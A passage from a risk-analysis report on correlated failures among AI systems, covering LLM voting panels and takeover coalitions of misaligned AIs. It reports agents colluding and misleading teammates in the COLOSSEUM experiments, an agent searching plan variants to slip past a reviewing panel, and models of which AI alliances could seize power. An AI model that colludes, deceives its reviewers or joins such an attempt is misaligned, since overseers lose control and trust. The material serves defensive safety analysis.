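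In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by having twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Groups of three achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions, so asking one model to write in three languages is much less effective than using three models.

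### Votes that rest on the same evidence

Even models with completely different weaknesses can fail together if they all receive the same false information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study groups of AI agents that must approve an action before it happens. In one example, the proposed action is deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, but three queries are running on it. If every reviewer relies on that service, even a unanimous vote is based on a single faulty reading.

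He and Yu therefore count sources instead of voters. They look for the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to get an action approved. If three out of five reviewers must approve and three of the five use the same outdated data, that number is one. In this report's terms, k is 3 if a failure means a wrong vote and 1 if it means a faulty source.

They prove that adding reviewers without requiring more approvals can never raise this minimum. This is another case of the earlier result that adding a system cannot lower the risk when k stays fixed. Requiring more approvals doesn't help either if one source reaches every reviewer.

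The simulations show how large the effect could be when one source contains a fault and an unsafe action needs approval from two of three reviewers.

| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved, two of three needed | Unsafe actions approved, all three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

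These percentages depend on how likely He and Yu assumed a reviewer was to believe a faulty source. In one set of calculations that chance was 94%. Because this is far above one half, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single reviewer, 99.0% of the time with three reviewers and 99.8% with five. Real models might notice something odd about the data. He and Yu have designed 120 tasks to test this, but report no results from real models. The simulations also leave out flaws common to all copies of a model, and including them would make the bottom row look worse.

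Separate sources also make a fault easier to notice. Under the two-out-of-three rule, reviewers who used the same model disagreed in 26% of simulated cases when they shared a source and in 91% when they didn't. A system can treat disagreement as a warning instead of outvoting the minority. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A wrong result could get through only if both programs made the same mistake, but a mistake by either one could stop the trains.

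Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements between their models to a human reviewer, who would also sometimes be wrong. This would not catch an error in the page, since all three models read the same one. Their experiment could not have detected such an error either, because the agency's list was also the answer key. A fourth model might catch it by reading the manufacturer's safety data sheet instead of the same page, unless the manufacturer had copied its hazard codes from the agency.

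## Panels of language models that vote: Condorcet's theorem and its limits

A company that asks three models to vote could as easily ask thirty. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a larger panel is more likely to be right. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of voting wrongly and that voters err independently. If p is below one half, adding voters two at a time makes a wrong majority less likely, and its probability falls towards zero. If p is above one half, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, so the best panel is a single voter.

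| Voters | Majority wrong if each errs 40% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| 101 | about 2% | about 98% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters notoriously violate the independence assumption, which they blame for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Using premises they consider easier to defend, they prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

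The theorem also assumes that every question is equally hard. Language models, like the missile-defence programs, are much more likely to err on some questions than on others, so a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that voting helps.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that as more copies of one model vote, the result settles on the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not it is correct. They tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy that had to answer before explaining itself was right 34.3% of the time. A vote among five copies was right 34.1% of the time, even though at least one of thirty copies was right on 54.4% of the problems.

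### Approving unsafe actions and blocking safe ones

A panel that reviews an AI agent's actions can err by approving an unsafe action or by blocking a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same problem in organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They call an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs everyone's approval, and a polyarchy if one approval is enough.

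If every reviewer has to approve an action, an unsafe action gets through only if all of them wrongly approve it, which is a best-shot structure. But a single mistaken objection blocks a safe action, which is a weakest-link structure. If one approval is enough, the two structures are reversed. In general, when m of n reviewers must approve, it takes m mistakes to let an unsafe action through and n − m + 1 mistakes to block a safe one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising m by one means it takes one more mistake to let an unsafe action through and one fewer to block a safe one.

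The table shows the effect for five independent reviewers who each approve 20% of unsafe actions and object to 10% of safe ones.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41.0% |

Which row is best depends on what each mistake costs and how often unsafe actions come up. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how much consensus a committee should require. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply their approach to language models and combine the two considerations in one number:

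κ = (share of actions that are unsafe × cost of approving one) / (share that are safe × cost of blocking one).

The panel should then choose the number of approvals that minimises

(chance of blocking a safe action) + κ × (chance of approving an unsafe one).

Suppose one action in a thousand is unsafe. If approving an unsafe action does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, κ is about 0.1 and the best rule is to require three approvals out of five. If it does 10,000 times as much harm, the panel should require four approvals, and at a million times it should require all five. Above about 1.8 million times, it is better to block every action without consulting the panel, because even a unanimous panel approves too many unsafe actions. A majority vote is therefore a poor default for a safety panel, since there is no safety reason to treat the two mistakes as equally harmful.

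### An error floor that more voters cannot lower

These figures assume independent reviewers. To allow for shared errors, Li and Hai use a model with one common factor. Each reviewer i has a score

Z_i = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i,

where W and all the ε's are independent standard normal variables. Every reviewer shares W, which can stand for how easy the case is for language models in general, while ε_i belongs to reviewer i alone. A reviewer errs when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), the level that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Each reviewer therefore still errs with probability p, and ρ, the latent correlation, determines how much of the score they have in common.

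In a very large panel the individual parts average out. The majority is then wrong whenever W is so low that each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, which happens when √ρ × W is below Φ⁻¹(p). If p is below one half, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For any positive ρ this is above zero. The table gives the floor for three values of ρ. The lowest and highest mark the range containing the middle 90% of Li and Hai's estimates for pairs of open-weight models from different families, and 0.6 is close to the average.

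| Each reviewer's error rate | Floor at ρ = 0.24 | Floor at ρ = 0.6 | Floor at ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| 5% | 0.04% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.13% | 0.6% |

At the average correlation, voting among reviewers who each err 20% of the time would remove less than a third of a single reviewer's errors, even with an unlimited number of reviewers. Voting removes a larger share of errors when the reviewers are better, although they have fewer errors to remove.

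*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, even the best possible rule for combining their answers has the same error floor. The proof covers only rules that see nothing but the answers, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who looks up new evidence.

Correlation weakens the strictest rule, which requires unanimous approval, the most. With ρ at 0.6, the five reviewers in the example above would all approve an unsafe action about 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.03% without correlation. Blocking everything then becomes better once approving an unsafe action does about 20,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, instead of 1.8 million times.

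Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than approval with one objection when reviewers' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. On a good case, at least one of nine fairly independent reviewers will usually object by mistake. If all nine approve, the more likely explanation may be that the case is bad and has a flaw none of them can see.

### How 28 models voted

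Li and Hai had 28 models cast a total of 174,384 votes to approve or reject cases in four tasks. The cases were factual claims to be checked against evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of the mathematics solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs had a small change that made them fail a test.

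Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. For models that err half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between their errors, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured with other models and questions. Repeated answers from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers reduced the loss by only 0.001.

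Li and Hai checked whether this information is useful by estimating error rates and correlations on half the cases and testing voting rules on the other half. They used values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and multiplied the losses by 100.

| How the panel chose the number of approvals | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

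The total reduction is 15.7%, and about 82% of it came from accounting for cost alone. A company that knows roughly what its two kinds of mistake cost can get most of the benefit without measuring any correlations. But a κ of 4 is far smaller than the values a catastrophe implies. When more is at stake, the best voting rules move towards unanimity, where ignoring correlation is most dangerous, so the 82% figure is a poor guide for safety panels.

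The correlation estimates are also rough. More than three-quarters of the fitted correlation matrices had to be adjusted to be mathematically possible. The estimates still improved predictions on new cases, explaining 97% of the variation in loss, compared with 84% when independence was assumed.

Enlarging the panel from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss by 11% to 21% on three of the tasks but raised it by about 3% on mathematics. Many of the smaller models did little better than chance at checking mathematics, so the increase may be Condorcet's theorem working in reverse.

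### The panel and its best member

Kohli's nine-model panel shows how little a large panel can add. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between two members' errors. With n = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. However many models joined, an average correlation that high would keep the figure below 2.6.

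The next table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with the accuracy predicted for independent voters who make the same kinds of error. In the first three tasks, models draw inferences from short texts, and in the fourth they choose the better of two answers.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
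| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, dropping a member improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and estimating each model's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any task.

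In the first task, there were 51 questions that all nine models got wrong, and on 29 of them they all gave the same wrong answer. A company that sent every split vote to a human would have checked 681 questions and still missed those 29. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent.

The questions may partly explain this result, since the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison may overstate the people's advantage, because their own votes determined the correct answers.

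A test with a more reliable answer key gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong options 87% of the time on average.

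Some of the shared failures had obvious common causes. A few questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a recent court ruling that was probably missing from their training data.

### When voting helped

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true only in comparison with the best models. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, almost ten points below the vote, and only four of them beat the vote. As with the chemical hazard pages, the vote is most useful to someone who doesn't know which models are best, though testing them on a few hundred questions with known answers would have been enough to find one of those four.

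The same distinction explains some apparent disagreements in the literature. Earlier research on PoLL found that a panel of smaller, diverse models could outperform a single large judge. Kohli points out that this research compared panels with the average judge, which a panel beats easily, rather than with the best one.

Choosing a panel's members carefully can improve it more than adding members. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that makes different mistakes may help more than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes. They build a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. In tests on medical exam questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this method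 beat picking the most accurate models when both used the same number of queries.

Averaging models' estimates can help where voting doesn't. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough numerical estimates, such as physical or demographic quantities. Copies of one model shared the same bias on each question, so averaging their estimates reduced the error by only about 6%. But a team of five models from different families did better than any of its members, presumably because some guessed too high where others guessed too low. On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member.

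Letting the models talk to one another has had mixed results. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models see each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose by 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 points with 29 partners. Much of this gain probably came from a second chance to work on the problem, since the first round asked for an answer before any reasoning. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that debate made small models worse at judging whether an answer was correct, in every arrangement they tried. Simple votes among three of their five best judges added only 0.06 points to an accuracy of about 89%.

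### Why good panels look divided

Someone who consults a panel usually sees the votes but doesn't know the right answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers will appear divided, with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is divided on about 61% of questions.

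As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. If the advisers are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. At lower accuracy, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough, which takes 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and 6 at 60%.

If a company asked a human to look whenever any of the 20 advisers disagreed, the human would therefore have to check 88% of the questions, and would almost always confirm the majority's answer. The size of the split is more informative than whether anyone disagreed. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

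Neither a split nor a unanimous vote shows whether the advisers are accurate. Twenty advisers who are each wrong 90% of the time split as often as twenty who are each right 90% of the time. But too little disagreement can be a warning that advisers share errors. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 32% of the questions in the first task, compared with the roughly 3% expected from independent errors. Easy questions account for part of such a gap, but Sasahara and colleagues suggest that any shortfall in disagreement that remains after allowing for difficulty and unequal accuracy is evidence of shared errors.

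Their calculations treat both answers alike, but a safety panel should not. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that if a minority answer points to a serious risk, the system keep the warning visible even when it presents the majority's conclusion.

### From wrong answers to harmful votes

As far as anyone can tell, the errors in all these experiments were unintentional. The results are good evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently. If nine models often misread the same sentence in the same way, anyone who relies on them to catch dangerous acts should have to show that they don't also miss the same ones.

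The measured correlations are much weaker evidence about misaligned behaviour, where a model votes for a harmful act because of its aims. Two models might make the same arithmetic mistakes but have different aims, or know different things but both follow the same instruction hidden in the material they are reviewing. A misaligned reviewer could answer every benchmark question correctly and still vote the wrong way on the one action that bears on its aims, so a low error rate on benchmarks doesn't show that p is low for that vote.

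Correlations between reviewers are also hard to measure when failures are rare. Li and Hai could not reliably estimate them for models that approved or rejected more than 95% of the good or bad cases, and a competent safety reviewer would be such a model. Suppose two reviewers each miss one unsafe action in a thousand, and half of those misses are shared. Even if all 1,557 cases in the four tasks had been unsafe actions, there would be a 46% chance of never seeing the two fail together.

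Unlike a benchmark question, an agent that wants approval can look for a version of its plan that the panel will accept. If each version independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, an agent that tries a thousand versions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The panel's average error rate on ordinary cases therefore probably understates how often a determined agent would get past it.

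## Alliances of misaligned systems: how large a coalition would be needed

The reviewers in the last section failed together by accident, because they shared blind spots. Misaligned systems might also act together on purpose. Suppose several companies and governments run powerful AIs, none of which could seize power alone. An alliance of these AIs might still succeed, so the risk depends on how large the alliance would have to be and how likely it is to form. Here, a system fails if it is misaligned, meaning that it would join an attempt to seize power that it expected to succeed.

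### Simple games

Game theorists use simple games to study which groups can get their way by acting together. *Topology of Simple Games* (2025) defines a simple game as a finite set of players and a rule that gives each group of players, or coalition, the value 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. A winning coalition must still win when more players join. This rule is the structure function again, with players in place of machine parts.

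A minimal winning coalition wins, but would lose if any member left. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 8* gives an example with four players. Player 1 can win with any one partner, while the other three can win without player 1 only if they all join. The minimal winning coalitions are therefore the three pairs that include player 1 and the trio of the other players.

Defenders care about blocking coalitions. Machover and Terrington (2014), in *Mathematical structures of simple voting games*, call a coalition blocking if everybody outside it forms a losing coalition. Airiau's narrower definition also requires that the blocking coalition be unable to win. The broader definition fits this case better, because loyal systems that can block a takeover will prevent it whether or not they could win a contest themselves.

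### Five systems and a quota

Suppose five systems, A to E, control 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the resources that matter for seizing power, such as computing power, money and access to important networks. If a coalition needs at least 51% to win, there are six minimal winning coalitions.

| Minimal winning coalition | Combined share |
|---|---|
| A and B | 55% |
| A, C and D | 65% |
| A, C and E | 60% |
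| A, D and E | 55% |
| B, C and D | 60% |
| B, C and E | 55% |

Whether misaligned systems can win depends on which systems they are as well as how many. A and B can win together, but B, D and E can't, because they control exactly half and winning takes more than half.

If each system is misaligned with probability p, independently of the others, the risk comes from adding up every winning group. One pair wins, as do eight of the ten trios, all five groups of four and the full set, so the probability that the misaligned systems could win together is

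p²(1 − p)³ + 8p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p at 5%, this is 0.31%, about a sixteenth of the risk from a single system that controlled everything. Dividing the resources more evenly lowers the risk further. With five equal systems, any three would be needed and the risk would be 0.12%. With ten equal systems, the risk would be about 0.0003%, because the quota is a fixed share of the resources and more systems would be needed to reach it.

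The result depends heavily on the quota. The last column of the next table assumes that half of the failures come from a common cause, as in the earlier mixture.

| Share needed to win | Fewest systems that could win | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| 31% | 2 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 51% | 2 | 0.31% | 2.7% |
| 67% | 3 | 0.03% | 2.5% |

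At a quota of 30%, A can win alone, B can win with any one partner, and C can win with either D or E. The five systems are then more dangerous than one system that controls everything, because A alone carries the same 5% risk and the coalitions without A add to it. Raising the quota to 31% stops A from winning alone and cuts the risk by more than two-thirds.

The realistic quota probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. Lasting control of the world seems to require more than half of the relevant power, since otherwise the rest could unite and take it back. Destruction might require much less. At a quota of 30%, A could win, and so could B and C without A. That makes no sense if winning means ruling the world, but it is quite possible if winning means wrecking the power grid. A lower quota also makes the defenders' task harder. Loyal systems and people must keep half of the resources away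 from a coalition that needs 51%, but more than 70% away from one that needs 30%.

Nobody knows how to measure these shares for real AI systems, and a coalition's power may not equal the sum of its members' shares. Parisel points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. Each agent looks harmless when someone reviews its permissions separately, but the pair can do something neither could do alone. Adding up individual shares would miss this, so a small coalition could be more powerful than its resources suggest.

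### How large an alliance would form

In 1962, the political scientist William Riker proposed a principle that predicts the size of alliances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes two versions. The formal version applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. If the players are rational, have perfect information and can pay one another for support, only minimum winning coalitions form. The looser version, for real life, predicts that people will build coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure victory, since an unnecessary ally would take a share of the winnings and add nothing.

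Other political scientists disputed the formal version. In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Shepsle replied to one critic, Robert Butterworth, that Butterworth's analysis had left out something important. Hardin, in *Hollow Victory*, concluded that Riker's proof was inadequate for zero-sum bargaining games in general and that the principle holds only for a very restricted class of them.

Misaligned AIs might not satisfy the assumptions anyway. They would be unsure of one another's strength and of how people would respond, so under the looser version they might want a comfortable margin over 51%. The list of minimal winning coalitions is best read as showing how few systems would be enough, which is what a defender needs to know, rather than as predicting which ones would take part.

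### From enough misaligned systems to an alliance

The 0.31% is the probability that enough systems are misaligned. To take over, they would also have to find one another, agree on a plan, divide the gains, trust each other to keep the bargain, and avoid detection. If they managed all this half the time, the risk would fall to about 0.15%. The risk could also be higher than 0.31%, because misaligned systems might trick loyal ones, or people, into helping them.

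Trust may be the hardest part of forming an alliance. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies coalitions whose members can turn on one another after they win. In its model, a group with more than half of the power can push out everyone else, the winners divide the gains in proportion to their power, and nobody can make binding promises about what happens next.

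In the five-system example, A and B could defeat the other three. But A, being stronger than B, could then push B out, so B should refuse to join. An alliance of A, D and E has the same problem, because A is stronger than D and E combined. An alliance of B, C and E is safer for its members. None of them is stronger than the other two combined, and if any two pushed out the third, the stronger would then turn on the weaker. The weaker one can foresee this, so it has a reason to stay loyal to the three-way alliance.

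Each of B, C and E also gets a larger share in this alliance than in any other stable one that could win. The model therefore predicts that they would rule together and exclude A, the strongest system. If fear of betrayal prevented every unstable alliance, the risk would fall from 0.31% to 0.08%, mostly because A and B could no longer win as a pair.

This argument is less reassuring if AIs can make commitments that people can't. If A and B could inspect each other's code, or hand power to a successor they designed together, they might trust each other enough for their alliance to hold. The argument also works only if B, the weaker partner, foresees that A would betray it. If B doesn't foresee this and joins, people still lose control, even if A later betrays B.

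Small alliances are easier to keep secret. If each member has a 10% chance of exposing the plot before it succeeds, two members keep it secret 81% of the time, five members 59% and twenty members 12%. An alliance that recruits extra members to improve its chances of winning is also more likely to be discovered.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can design AI systems to prevent such alliances. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He proposes dividing large tasks among AIs with rival roles. Some would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with advice from further AIs, and specialised agents would carry it out while others monitored them.

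Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and their knowledge, histories and objectives vary more. It also becomes harder if designers restrict communication, have the systems make single decisions instead of interacting repeatedly, and tell each system only what it needs for its task. He thinks designers would want most of these features anyway, since varied critics catch more mistakes.

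Drexler's most important condition is that collusion should fail unless every system joins. If a single honest critic can expose a deceptive plan, the plan succeeds only if every critic colludes, which is a best-shot structure. Collusion is easier in the five-system example, because two systems might be enough. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for systems that answer questions and check one another's answers, and weaker for agents that already control large resources.

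Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thinks the critics would collude. He argues that if twenty entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris for people to expect to make them betray one another instead. Each could predict how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People couldn't join the bargain because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough. If people could, Yudkowsky adds, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need twenty.

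Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how independent the systems' decisions would be. Suppose each of twenty critics is 90% likely to collude. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty collude is only about 12%. If they all make the same decision for the same reasons, the chance is 90%, and adding more critics doesn't lower it. Drexler wants to make the systems different enough that their decisions are closer to independent. Yudkowsky expects capable systems to reach the same conclusion despite their differences, because they would all benefit from cooperating.

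AIs with different goals could gain from an alliance even if only one of them could end up controlling the future. Another participant in the debate objected that this would make them rivals. Suppose an AI values controlling the world at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If it refuses to cooperate with a second AI and people shut both down, it gets 0. If they take over together and toss a coin for control, it expects 0.5. The alliance would be worthless only if the AI valued its rival's victory at −1 instead of 0. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that anyone could build such a pair with current training methods.

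For the same reason, Riker's principle may not apply. A contest against people is not zero-sum for the AIs, so they might accept more allies than they need to win if this makes a shutdown less likely.

An AI also has reasons to defect. If people shut down any system they catch deceiving them but spare one that confesses, each conspirator has to worry that another will confess first. An AI might be unable to tell whether an invitation to collude is real or a test. These incentives depend on people still being able to shut the systems down and keep their promises to those that confess.

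Larger numbers can also work against the defenders. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily find enough supporters for a coup in a larger one. Drexler replies that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. These points can both be true, because a larger circle helps a plot that needs five members, since the number of possible recruits grows while the number needed, k, stays fixed, but hinders a plot that needs everyone.

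Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails to resist it doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky agrees that there must be some possible set of superintelligences in which one would betray the others, but he doubts that developers could find it in time. He also grants that people might keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but asks how those AIs would protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler's answer is to have them help design and build strong defences before the stronger systems arrive.

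davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sets out a plan for using powerful AI safely, and in the discussion that followed he took a position between the two. He finds it convincing that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this would take careful design and large groups of systems. With only two AIs and no constraints, as when one debates another in front of a human judge, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 100% as the AIs become superintelligent.

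This seems about right. Drexler gives good reasons to doubt that collusion is inevitable, but people would have to create and maintain the conditions he relies on. A handful of AIs from rival companies, all connected to the internet and free to communicate, would meet few of those conditions.

### When the systems are alike

Diversity is one of Drexler's conditions, but Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubts there will be much of it. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing system or adapt one. Competitors that trained their own would probably imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and this could pass flaws from one to the other.

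Hubinger concludes that all the leading AIs will probably be about equally aligned or misaligned. If they are misaligned, their similarity would make it easy for them to coordinate. They could also wait until they were strong enough to succeed and then act at the same moment, so people might get no warning from an earlier failed attempt.

In the five-system example, this means that failures have a common cause. If all failures were shared, the risk would be 5% at any quota, and dividing resources among five companies would bring no benefit.

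Critics of Hubinger's argument point out that AIs built in the same way may still have different goals, because companies adapt them to different tasks with different data. Similarity also does not guarantee cooperation. People are very similar and still fail to cooperate, and even two identical AIs would be in conflict if each wanted resources for itself. Hubinger replies that this later adaptation may only direct a general system to a task, without changing its ultimate goal.

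Similar systems are more likely to be misaligned at the same time, and once misaligned they may find it easier to work together. The objection about selfish copies applies only to whether they would cooperate. Even if Hubinger is wrong about that, shared flaws would still make it more likely that enough misaligned systems exist.

### Experiments with colluding agents

OpenAI agents worked together in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face (described in a later section), but controlled experiments can better show what helps a coalition succeed. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software work and moving patients through hospitals. The agents talked before they acted, and each team was supposed to maximise its score on the task.

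With the score, Nakamura and colleagues could measure collusion by what agents did as well as by what they wrote. They compared the coalition's average "regret", or how far a result falls short of the best one available, with everyone else's. A separate language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion. The two measures often gave different results. Some agents planned to collude but didn't act on their plans, while others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

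One experiment tested whether agents would collude without being told to. When two agents with ordinary instructions could talk privately, they gained an advantage over their teammates in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because if private conversation had no effect and each model were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, 11 or more would show a gain about a third of the time. When the pair was told to maximise its own combined score, it gained an advantage in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

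The hospital task is the most relevant to coalition size. Most agents ran a department such as surgery or radiology, while one, the provisioner, moved scarce supplies to where they were needed. Some coalitions included the provisioner, and others contained only departments from the same hospital. The researchers gave the coalitions one of three aims: to benefit themselves without lowering the team's score, to benefit themselves whatever happened to the team, or to damage the team even at their own expense.

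| Coalition's aim | What the figures measure | With the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit itself, leave the team's score intact | Coalition's regret (lower means more success) | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Damage the team at its own expense | Whole team's regret (higher means more success) | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.20 |

The first row's figures for coalitions with the provisioner also include coalitions that ignored the team's score. Coalitions with the provisioner did better because it controlled supplies that every department needed, whereas a department could do little beyond managing its own patients. The five-system example also shows that an agent's position can matter as much as the number of its allies. Learning that A was misaligned would raise the risk of a winning coalition from 0.31% to 5.7%, while learning the same about E would raise it only to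 0.95%.

Even colluding agents had trouble dividing the gains. In the software task, colluders sometimes claimed authority over their teammates or offered them favours to get the work they wanted. In the worst cases, these tactics more than doubled the coalition's regret because the colluders all went for the same attractive job. Giving teammates misleading advice that seemed helpful worked more consistently. In the scheduling task, teammates' belief in a false claim generally grew as more agents repeated it, although the team's overall score often suffered less. This supports the worry that a coalition could get help from agents that are not misaligned.

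These experiments are better evidence of what a coalition can do than of whether one would form. In the hospital experiment, the researchers chose the colluders and gave them their aims. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results can't settle whether diversity prevents collusion, which is Drexler and Hubinger's main disagreement. The tasks were also short and gave the agents little opportunity to betray one another later.

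Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing private messages and checking agents' claims against reliable records both significantly reduced collusion. They also recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for agents in powerful positions, such as the provisioner.

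## Harmful behaviour that spreads between agents: the contagion threshold

Harmful behaviour can spread from agent to agent without a plan, unlike an alliance of misaligned systems, which needs one. An agent might follow a malicious instruction in a shared file, repeat another agent's mistake, or continue something harmful that another agent began. In this section, an agent fails when it adopts the harmful behaviour, whether on its own or from others.

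Spread can make a catastrophe that takes many failures almost as likely as one that takes a single failure. Suppose 100 agents each have a 0.1% chance per year of failing on their own, and a catastrophe takes ten failures. If failures are independent, the risk is about 10^-17. If a first failure has an even chance of spreading to at least nine other agents, the risk is about 4.9%. In general, if a is the chance that one failure grows to k failures, the risk is roughly

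1 − (1 − a × p)^n,

which is the weakest-link formula with p multiplied by a.

The earlier results on adding a system depend on the assumption that the new system does not change how the others behave. An agent that can pass a failure on to others violates this assumption, so adding it may raise the risk even if k also rises.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. At the start of an outbreak, when almost everyone is still unaffected, it is roughly

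R = contacts per day × chance that a contact adopts the behaviour × days until someone corrects the agent.

With two contacts a day, a 25% chance of adoption and four days until correction, R is 2. Correcting agents twice as fast would bring it down to 1.

Below 1, outbreaks die out. One failure then leads to 1/(1 − R) failures on average, counting itself, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Above 1, spread can take off, although it may still die out early by chance. In the simplest model, with random contacts and no agent affected twice, the chance z that one failure takes off solves

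z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

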